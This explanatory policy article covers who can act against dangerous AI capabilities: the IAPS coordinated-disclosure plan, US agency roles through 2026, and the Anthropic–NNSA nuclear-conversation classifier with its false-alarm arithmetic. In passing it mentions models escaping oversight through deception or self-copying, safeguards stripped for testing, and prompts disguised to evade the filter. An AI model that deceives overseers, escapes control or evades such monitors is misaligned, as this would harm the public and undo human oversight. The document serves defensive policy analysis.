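# Who can act against a dangerous AI capability: government agencies, AI developers, DNA synthesis companies and compute providers

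## What a defender is, and the three kinds

In AI policy, a defender is a person or organisation that can act to reduce the harm from a dangerous capability of an AI model. Policy researchers borrowed the idea from computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and the maker tries to have a repair ready before criminals learn of it. A dangerous AI capability seldom has such a simple repair. The harm would happen in a laboratory, hospital network or power station that the model's developer does not run, so more people may have to act.

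Suppose testers find, shortly before a model's release, that it can help a person with little training design a toxin. The developer, which is the company that trained the model, could postpone the release, block questions about toxins, or answer them only for biologists whose identity it has checked. A health department could test the design in a secure laboratory and start work on a treatment. A DNA synthesis company, which makes DNA to order, could refuse to make the gene for the toxin. A compute provider, which rents out the chips and data centres on which models run, could refuse to host a copy of the model whose protections had been removed. Each of them can take only some of these measures, so the developer, for example, cannot stop a shipment of DNA.

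### The terms

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that could cause serious harm to public safety or security but may also be useful for defence. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software helps both people who want to exploit them and people who want to repair them. "Dual-use" here describes anything that can do both good and harm, whereas export officials use it for goods with both civilian and military uses.

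Much of the American debate started from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of the danger:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
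- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically;
- escaping human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards or it needed some easy modification before it became dangerous. The criterion was the model's underlying ability, on the reasonable assumption that safeguards sometimes fail.

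The White House (2025) notified Congress that an order signed on 20 January 2025 had revoked this order. The revoked order's nearest successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, is narrower. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials are to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, so the test excludes biology and loss of control. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

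The terms "finder", "coordinator" and "defender" come from *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A finder is whoever first identifies a dual-use capability: a developer's own staff, an evaluator it has hired, a government tester or an outside researcher. A coordinator is an office that receives finders' reports, sorts them and passes them on. Defenders are the people who receive those reports and can act on them. A shorter memo on the same plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, also counts as a defender anyone who could use the capability for defence. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer that discovers a problem in its own model is both a finder and a defender.

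None of this settles how dangerous a capability has to be before anyone reports it. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the proposal independently complained that the existing definitions were too vague. With vague definitions, a company that fears liability may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while another may stay silent because it doubts that the law would protect its report. Two officials can also agree that a danger is "high" when one has ten deaths in mind and the other a thousand.

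### What each kind of defender can do

The proposal sorts defenders into three kinds. The first is government agencies responsible for a particular risk, and the second is companies that build advanced AI. The third is all other defenders, including compute providers, DNA synthesis companies, universities, cyber defence teams and other bodies with a role in their own field. IAPS limited the plan to American companies, law and government, so "government" here means the US federal government.

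For each kind of defender, the paper lists possible responses to news of a dangerous capability. It lists compute providers separately from the other private bodies, so the table below has four groups.

| Who acts | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Find out how bad it is | Study whether the power grid needs stronger protection; order tests of similar models to see whether they share the capability |
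| | Protect the likely targets | Use the model to find and close weaknesses in important computer systems; ask or compel DNA synthesis companies to improve their checks |
| | Change the rules at home | Make the model's owner guard it better against theft; create an oversight body for AI |
| | Deal with other countries | Gather intelligence on foreign use; warn allies; tighten export controls; negotiate common rules |
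| AI developers | Reduce the immediate risk | Restrict who may use the model, how often and for what; withdraw it; pause training or release; secure the model's files |
| | Help others prepare | Lend experts to government; help officials search for weaknesses with the model |
| Compute providers | Guard and watch | Protect customers' models from theft; keep records and look for customers who evade reporting rules, much as banks check for money laundering |
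| | Enforce | Refuse to host a model; shut down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm |
| Other private bodies | Depends on the danger | Develop DNA checks that do not rely only on resemblance to known pathogens; work with developers to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure |

Much of what government agencies can do is get others to act. An agency asks DNA synthesis companies to check their orders, compels developers to guard their files, and needs a developer's model before it can use it to search for weaknesses. Developers and compute providers could take most of the actions listed for them on their own machines the same day. The bodies in the last row get the least attention, with one example for biology and one for cybersecurity, although some of them control things an attacker needs.

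The table, compiled from desk research and interviews, lists actions that might be possible. For example, it includes "refuse to host a model" but doesn't explain how the provider would learn what the model was doing.

### Access, knowledge and permission

Whether a defender can take the actions the table assigns to it depends on its access, its knowledge and what the law lets it do. According to the proposal, AI developers have unusually broad access to their own systems, knowledge of them and legal freedom to act on them.

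Access means control over something that the harm passes through, such as the model, the logs of its conversations, a shipment or a server. For example, if an AI program is copying itself from machine to machine, a compute provider can cut off a server the program is using. The provider can do this because it controls the server, even if it doesn't understand how the program works.

A defender that has access needs knowledge to recognise danger. American agencies hold classified information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that a developer's staff are not ordinarily allowed to see. A developer could therefore read a whole conversation and miss a detail that a weapons specialist would have noticed. But the Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges that much of the expertise on advanced models and their risks is in companies and civil society, and that government will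 take time to build its own.

Legal permission is easy to overlook because it often concerns steps that look helpful. If a researcher suspects that a model can design an illegal drug, the surest check is to make the drug, which may be a crime. Developers have hesitated to compare test results with one another, partly because they do not know whether competition law allows it. Legal permission matters just as much when a company refuses a customer or an agency orders a model off the market.

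Few defenders have all three, which is why the memo's example needs several of them. A developer finds that its model can discover and exploit weaknesses in simulated computer systems, and it tells the coordinator. The report goes to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps to protect civilian networks. CISA confirms that the model can find certain weaknesses in older systems. It then signs a priority contract with the developer and the operators of critical infrastructure, who use the model to search those systems regularly and patch what it finds. The developer has the model, the operators have the machines, and CISA has knowledge of the threat and the authority to make the contract. CISA could do nothing if either the developer or the operators declined.

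### From capability to harm

Defenders also differ in when they can act. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: development of the capability, its diffusion to users, harmful use, an initial harm, and the wider impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal has an AI model write deceptive emails to a company's staff, which is the harmful use. The initial harm occurs if one of the emails gets the criminal into the company's files. The wider impact may come much later, when a foreign state that bought the files copies a weapon.

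Measures at the first two steps change what models can do or who gets them. The paper calls measures at the later steps adaptation, and divides them into avoidance, defence and remedy. For avoidance, the company in the example could make its staff's contact details harder to find. For defence, it could train staff to spot false emails and let very few of them open the sensitive files. For remedy, it could keep some misleading documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen.

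To place defenders along the chain, it helps to treat one form of avoidance, the bottleneck, as a separate link. A bottleneck is something an attacker must still obtain after using the model. It may be physical, like the DNA for a toxin, or digital, like an unpatched vulnerability in a server. The links are then training, access, use, bottleneck, damage and response, in that order.

Developers can act at the first three links, as can compute providers when a model trains or runs on rented machines. A developer is in a strong position there while it keeps the model on its own systems, because it can read the logs and close accounts. It can do neither once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. DNA synthesis companies can act at the bottleneck for biology, and software makers and network operators can do so for cyberattacks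 by fixing the vulnerability. Hospitals and utilities limit the damage, for instance with backup power, and health and security agencies lead much of the response. Governments can also act at the earlier links, but mostly through rules and requests to private companies.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it, does not fit this chain well. Bernardi and colleagues note that such cases need not involve a user. Nobody has to obtain the model or order DNA, so checks on customers don't help, and much of the work falls to whoever runs the system and the machines it runs on. In their example, institutions gradually hand more of their important decisions to AI until people can no longer supervise them. Their suggestions, such as limits on automation and human approval for grave decisions, would do little against a program that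 is already breaking into servers.

The paper's main argument is that the early links weaken with time. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024 researchers counted 56 models, from 29 organisations, trained with more computing power than GPT-3. Each additional developer may skip safeguards or have its model stolen. A DNA company's check, by contrast, works the same whichever model the customer used. Controls on the model also hinder honest users, since a filter that blocks questions about virology also blocks students and vaccine researchers.

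This is a good reason to strengthen the later links, but a weaker reason to relax the early ones. Usually only a few companies have the most capable models at first, and during that time a developer's decision about access can hold back a capability for which no other defence exists yet. Bernardi and colleagues themselves want companies to release models in stages, to give everyone else time to adapt. They offer their lists of measures as an aid to thinking and don't claim that any particular measure works.

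### Lead time

Defenders' lead time is the time between when they learn of a capability and when it reaches people who would misuse it. According to the proposal, defenders can finish their work in that time only if attackers do not yet know that the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. Attackers can learn of the capability through a leak, a spy or a single post on social media. They can get the model through theft of the weights, premature publication or careless permissions inside the company. Even if none of these happens, other developers will in time train models as good.

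Loss of control adds a third condition, which is security strong enough to keep the system under control. Keeping information from criminals does little to help when the danger comes from the model itself.

The first condition is hard to reconcile with warning defenders, because each agency, company and laboratory that hears of a capability could leak the news. The paper acknowledges this problem with outside researchers, who find more faults when they get more access and can then publish them. It proposes a carefully ordered flow of information to those who need it, which is harder to achieve when the defenders include every DNA synthesis company or every operator of a water plant.

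The proposal uses two invented scenarios to illustrate how much time defenders might have, so its figures are not measurements. In one, a much wider group could build a similar biological design tool within six to twelve months. In the other, a hostile state matches an American cyber capability after a year. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says that the voluntary arrangement under Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, and that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90. A month may be enough to test a model, but it is very little time to replace old software in a power station and far too little to develop a vaccine.

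Staged release can lengthen the lead time. Anthropic first released Mythos, a model that is notably good at finding and exploiting serious software weaknesses, to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026, then expanded access to about 200 in June. But lead time also has to be counted from a moment of discovery, and several experts consulted for the proposal said that capabilities may instead grow in small steps, none of them alarming enough to set off a response.

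The right defender should also depend on the danger. The proposal suggests that the Department of Health and Human Services could be a key defender against biological weapons, while for loss of control the most relevant defender may be the developer, which can quickly contain or retire the model. This is plausible, since an outbreak is a medical emergency and the developer can usually shut the model down. Real cases would weaken the argument if they showed developers and DNA companies stopping most biological attempts before a health department had anything to treat, or a runaway system doing its damage on machines that its developer could not reach.

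## A 2024 proposal to give each danger a lead agency

In 2024 a researcher who found that an AI model could help design a weapon had no obvious federal office to report it to. Executive Order 14110 made large developers send certain test results to the Commerce Department, but nobody there had the job of passing warnings on. For some dangers, no agency had the job of responding either. The IAPS proposal tried to fix both problems. Its first draft changed substantially as a result of 66 expert interviews.

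Under the plan, the coordinator forwards serious reports from finders to a working group, a standing team of agencies, companies and outside specialists that deals with one kind of danger. A lead agency runs each group, checks that the capability is real and organises the response. If the threat could kill hundreds of people or more, the President and the National Security Council take over coordination.

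### One place to report, six groups to respond

The reporting half of the plan comes from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the software industry's practice of telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. The person who finds the flaw keeps asking who else needs to know until all of those people have been told. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many makers' programs, an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can step in.

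The defence half comes from how the US government protects critical infrastructure. The government divides essential services into sectors and gives each one a Sector Risk Management Agency. For example, the Department of Energy is responsible for the energy sector. The Department of Homeland Security also watches for risks that cut across sectors.

The proposal uses a single office to receive reports and standing groups of agencies to respond to them. Someone reporting a danger involving a toxin may not know whether it is a matter for health officials, Homeland Security or the Pentagon, and with a single office they don't have to. The office can also use one standard form, and a company has one relationship to maintain instead of a dozen. Responding takes specialist knowledge that no single office could hold, since people who understand nuclear weapons don't usually know how viruses spread.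 Standing groups also save time, because the coordinator can write to all the relevant agencies at once and they already know whom to work with. A company that has a trusted contact at the health department could still call that person directly.

An appendix to the proposal sketches six groups and offers the choice of leads as tentative.

| Danger | Proposed lead | Some of the other members |
|---|---|---|
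| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Energy; the State Department's nonproliferation staff; the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC); National Institutes of Health; Homeland Security's weapons office |
| Cyberattacks | CISA | Cybersecurity offices at the Energy and Treasury departments |
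| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy | Several State Department offices; Homeland Security's weapons office |
| Deception, persuasion and political manipulation | CISA | Federal Election Commission; Federal Trade Commission; the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force; the State Department's Global Engagement Center |
| Model autonomy | A team inside the coordinator | Two Treasury offices, one of which works on terrorism and illicit finance |

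Most of these lead agencies already did related work. The health department had dealt with epidemics, and CISA had dealt with hackers. No agency did similar work on model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to make long-term plans, copy itself and acquire money. The coordinator would therefore keep reports about autonomy and organise the response itself until a more suitable agency was found. The shorter Federation of American Scientists memo assigned any remaining dangers to the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department. Both versions give the danger least like those the government has handled before to an office with no operational force of its own.

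The two documents also differ on where to put the coordinator. The longer one compares four options without choosing: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls; the AI Safety Institute; CISA; and a technology office at the Department of Energy. The memo chooses BIS, which was already receiving reports under the 2023 order and knew the chip industry. The longer paper includes an argument for the AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST doesn't regulate anyone, and a company may speak more freely to an office that can't punish it.

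### The biodesign scenario

The proposal tests its plan on a hypothetical biological design tool, an AI model that users can adapt with pathogen data to design viruses. Very few of the early versions' designs would work in a laboratory, but the share rises with each release. This creates two dangers. The tool could speed up work on a virus that spreads easily and has a long incubation period. It could also defeat DNA screening, because synthesis companies mostly compare orders with known dangerous sequences, and the tool can design a protein that does the same damage without resembling any of them.

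Academic biosecurity researchers discover this before release, while testing the new version for the developer. They get the dangerous designs out of it by training it further and connecting it to other software. They tell the company, which must then tell the coordinator if the law requires reports. If the law doesn't require reports and the company stays silent, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves through a protected whistleblower channel.

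The coordinator sends the report to the biological weapons group. The group's lead agency first has a military biological laboratory test whether the designs work, which also spares the researchers from making a dangerous virus to prove their point. The lead agency brings in the CDC, which has its own laboratories, and officials who work on nonproliferation and research oversight. Together they work out which pathogens the tool could produce and strengthen the country's defences against them.

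The slower measures follow. The lead agency keeps monitoring the tool and others like it, and asks the developer to give access only to people who belong to a recognised institution and have a reasonable purpose. Researchers and DNA companies develop screening for dangerous functions as well as known dangerous sequences. The government might require the tool to attach to each design a cryptographically signed certificate recording the user's request, which a DNA company could check for signs of harmful intent. Meanwhile, the federal agency that funds medical countermeasures explores whether the tool can improve vaccines.

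The sequence is sensible, but it depends heavily on the developer still controlling the tool. The paper's summary describes the tool as open-source, and a developer can't check the identity of people who have already downloaded a copy. The certificates have a similar weakness, because in the scenario a much wider group could build an equivalent tool within a year, and its designs wouldn't have certificates. DNA companies would then have to refuse every uncertified order, including a student's hand-made design, or accept that the scheme catches only people who used the approved tool. Better screening and new vaccines don't have this problem, though both take longer.

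In the paper's cyber scenario, a foreign adversary builds an equally capable hacking model a year later and attacks American infrastructure, but achieves very little because defenders have used the year to patch the major weaknesses. The biological scenario has no similar ending. This difference seems fair, since a patched server is safe from that particular attack, whereas a new vaccine still has to reach millions of people.

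### What it would cost

The coordinator would need about $8 million a year. Of that, $6 million would pay for fifteen staff at $400,000 each, which covers more than salary. Computer systems would cost another $1.5 million, outreach $300,000 and training $200,000. The estimate is adapted from what CISA spends on managing software vulnerabilities.

They expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. At 100 reports, the office would spend $80,000 on each, and each employee would handle about 7 a year. At 1,000 reports, it would spend $8,000 on each, and each employee would handle about 67 a year, which leaves less than four working days per report even if the staff did nothing else.

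The paper predicts that most early reports will come from five to ten companies that test their models roughly every quarter. If each company reported on all six dangers every time, that would make 120 to 240 reports a year. A total near 1,000 would have to come mainly from outside researchers and members of the public, whose reports the paper predicts will be more numerous and less credible. The budget also covers only receiving, sorting and forwarding reports. Other budgets would have to pay for testing a virus in a secure laboratory or scanning the power grid for weaknesses, and the proposal does not estimate the cost of the working groups.

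### What exists in late 2026

The 2024 Federation of American Scientists memo warned that a new administration or a court might overturn the reporting duty. The duty relied on the Defense Production Act, which officials had previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry. No court had to decide, because the new administration ended the duty in January 2025 by revoking the 2023 order. BIS had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it. Some state laws have since created their own reporting duties.

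The federal government now relies on voluntary testing by the former AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the centre's main subjects.

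These agreements give the testers more than the proposal asked for. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that the testers can find capabilities the safeguards would hide. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where weapons specialists can use their secret knowledge. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, the closest equivalent to the proposed working groups, although it is a single team covering every danger. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, so it does part of the coordinator's job.

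But no statute establishes the centre, and a developer can withdraw from its agreement. Its budget is also very small. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. That is only $2 million more than the proposal's budget for an office that would do no testing. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

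The centre's independence is in doubt too. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or the wishes of AI companies will shape the centre's results, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money. The IAPS proposal included a White House office in every working group to provide some oversight, so White House involvement is consistent with it. But the proposal also called for a coordinator that no single party could unduly influence, and a centre whose senior staff work for the President's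 advisers seems less likely to meet that requirement.

For cyberattacks, the government has built something closer to the plan. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and get patches to the people who need them. The proposed coordinator would instead handle reports about what AI models can do. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough for the order's voluntary early-access arrangement. Work that the proposal would have had CISA lead now falls to three agencies. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

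The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those at MITRE and Carnegie Mellon, assess the standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time, but the centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

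The persuasion group has fared worst. The Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut down its successor in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. That same month CISA, the proposed lead, put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. The group's other two members, the Federal Election Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, mainly police campaign finance and unfair business practices. If a developer now found that its model could manipulate voters on a large scale, it would have very few government specialists to report this to.

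Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office appears in three of the six groups (chemical, biological and nuclear). In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed dissolving the office and spreading its work around the department. Parts of the list were already out of date in 2024. It names the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office and Homeland Security's Office of Health Affairs as separate members, but the department had merged the nuclear office and most of the health office into the weapons office years earlier. Any such list needs someone to maintain it, which is a good argument for a permanent coordinator.

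In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Its members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is progress, since they had been reluctant to compare test results. But a warning from OpenAI to Google doesn't automatically reach the CDC, and companies outside the forum may never hear it.

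The federal government may return to the question of reporting. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes a White House task force, announced in October 2026, that has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. Its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, which have already happened by the time they are reported. The 2024 memo called for reports about capabilities so that defenders could act before an incident.

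### Objections to the plan

The Federation of American Scientists memo concedes much of the worry that capabilities will grow too gradually to set off any alarm. It calls the first version of the system a "fire alarm" that would catch sudden jumps better than slow growth, and says the models of 2024 gave no immediate cause for concern. It says Congress could fund continuous monitoring once there was firmer evidence of danger. That time has probably come, at least for cyberattacks, since the government now has a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. CAISI's repeated evaluations also suit gradual change better than a system that waits for someone to report a surprise. But as long as the results are unpublished, a DNA company or a hospital can't use them to see what is coming.

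A more ordinary problem is a flood of weak reports, which American police already face with online tips about child abuse. Under the proposal, the office would give trusted reporters an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue, and would explain its purpose clearly to the public. It would also sort reports by the action they call for, from monitoring to acting at once, adapting a method that CISA uses for software flaws. These measures should keep the workload manageable, but they favour people the office already knows, so an unknown student with an important discovery could wait behind a large company's routine results.

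Companies fear that the government will leak their secrets. The proposal recommends that reports leave out a model's architecture, training data and training techniques, and that officials exempt the rest from freedom of information requests. Defenders can usually prepare for what a model can do without knowing how its developer built it. The companies' objection is weaker now that five major developers let the government test unreleased models, which are far more sensitive than a written report. But the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

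Antitrust law is harder to deal with. Competition authorities worry when rivals exchange information that could help them divide a market, and a company's test results can show how good its next product will be. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally cause trouble. The IAPS memo calls for similar assurance for AI, through a legal safe harbour or a letter from the Federal Trade Commission promising not to act, but acknowledges that information about capabilities is more commercially sensitive. Companies have agreed to share some information through the Frontier Model Forum without a special law, though this may not include the results that matter most to their competitors.

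The plan covers only the United States, where most of the leading developers were, and leaves reporting systems in Britain and China to later research. That is a reasonable place to start, but the plan cannot make foreign developers report, and a virus designed with a foreign tool could reach an American city. Companies have begun to fill a little of this gap. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* notes that Microsoft made a testing agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute similar to its American one. Given the difference in budgets, British testers may well be the first to find the next dangerous capability in an American model, and they would need to know whom in the US government to tell.

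## Nuclear weapons: the US Department of Energy and Anthropic build a filter

In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) without a coordinator to direct it there. NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons, and the IAPS proposal would have made it the lead agency on nuclear dangers. Anthropic controlled Claude but couldn't reliably tell which answers would help someone build a nuclear bomb. NNSA's experts could tell, but they had no control over Claude and couldn't see what people asked it. By August 2025 the two had built a filter to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons.

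### Why a developer can't do this alone

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects Restricted Data, which covers all data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, and about producing the material for them, unless the government has declassified it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official decides that they should be. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper using only public sources, and the government classified his work.

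Three years later the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction. His ruling doesn't bind other courts. But a language model also combines scattered public facts, so by the same argument its answers could count as Restricted Data even if it wasn't trained on secret documents.

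The Energy Department's regulations make the doctrine less automatic. Under eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the online edition of federal regulations, the department can classify information that a private person produced without a government contract, but only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides to do so in writing. A developer would have to show the department a particular answer to find out whether they would classify it.

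The US Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime to pass on restricted data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose. Just asking a chatbot about bombs doesn't meet that definition. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment for those who act with intent and ten years for those who only have reason to believe. A company that tests its own model for safety has no such intent. But Zhang and Henderson note that the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article could do harm. A developer that has publicly warned of nuclear risks from AI would find it hard to plead ignorance. A developer that tests alone therefore takes a legal risk, which grows as staff obtain and share more dangerous answers.

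Even with a promise of immunity, the developer's staff would struggle to tell which of the chatbot's answers were correct. The regulations presume that general descriptions of how to produce nuclear material are unclassified, but that details of the critical steps are classified. A physicist without a security clearance might find a wrong detail as convincing as a dangerous one. Hiring a retired weapons designer wouldn't solve this problem. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets in published material, because confirmation can do further damage. A chatbot's private answers may not count as published, but an expert who told a company which were right would create the same danger.

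### From testing to a filter

NNSA's experts first tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before. The pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran until February 2025. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, said national security required testing whether AI produces information that poses nuclear or radiological risks. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings, so outsiders don't know whether either model gave dangerous help.

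After about a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team, so the company could learn what to look for without learning the secrets behind it.

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. They needed conversations to test it on, but Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy and NNSA had to protect its secrets. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the agency and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic made adjustments and they repeated the process. The company found this exchange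 between a secretive agency and a private business harder than the technical work.

In preliminary tests, the filter flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the tests used more than 300 prompts.

All the mistakes were harmful prompts that the filter missed. These made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which implies that about 73% of the set was harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones.

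Eighty prompts are too few to show that the filter very rarely raises a false alarm. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 80. The detection rate is also somewhat uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the filter and to test it. If the two sets were very similar, the filter would probably do worse on real users' questions.

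By August 2025 Anthropic was running the filter experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the filter wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The filter also caught some Anthropic testers who were sending deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know it was switched on. This is encouraging, though a real attacker would probably disguise the question more carefully. Anthropic reported that the filter performed well on real traffic, but gave no rate for false alarms or misses.

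### Why most flags would probably be false

When harmful conversations are very rare, even a good filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects, and 100 of those conversations are attempts to get help with a weapon. (These numbers are invented, because Anthropic hasn't published real ones.) At the detection rate from the test, the filter catches about 95 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, it raises 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred flags is then correct, even though the filter classifies about 99% of the conversations correctly.

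The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate, if a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag.

| Harmless conversations flagged | False alarms | Real attempts flagged | Share of flags that are real | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 36,996 | 95 | 0.3% | 3,091 hours |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% | 16 hours |

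A perfect detection rate would add only five real attempts. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would save reviewers 750 hours.

The second tool reduces the number of false alarms that people have to read. Suppose the first tool's false-alarm rate is 1%, and the second dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real attempts. People would have to read about 190 conversations, of which 90 would be real attempts. Five more real attempts would get through because of the second tool's mistakes. The calculation assumes that the same disguises don't work on both tools, which may be too optimistic if both are language models.

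If a company closed accounts after a single flag, most of them would belong to students and people asking about the news, so someone has to read the conversations first. Reviewers can quickly dismiss a chat about the news, but technical conversations are harder to judge, and the company's reviewers have the same problem with them as its testers. NNSA's experts could help, but the company would have to show them real users' conversations, which the artificial prompts were meant to avoid.

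### The partnership in 2026

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. No other developer appears to have announced such a filter. Some may have built one without announcing it, since the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material on this subject only after expert review. Each new developer would need time from NNSA's specialists. Computing facilities may be less of an obstacle than they were. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA has authorised its first cloud system for secret and restricted data, though mainly for scientific work.

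The original partnership is in doubt. In early 2026 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for weapons without human involvement or for mass domestic surveillance. The dispute was not about the filter, but an NNSA spokesperson said in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The six months have passed, and neither side appears to have announced what happened to the partnership.

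The order did not end all secret work with the company. In June a US official described a joint exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic's partners in that exercise were intelligence agencies, so it is weak evidence about NNSA.

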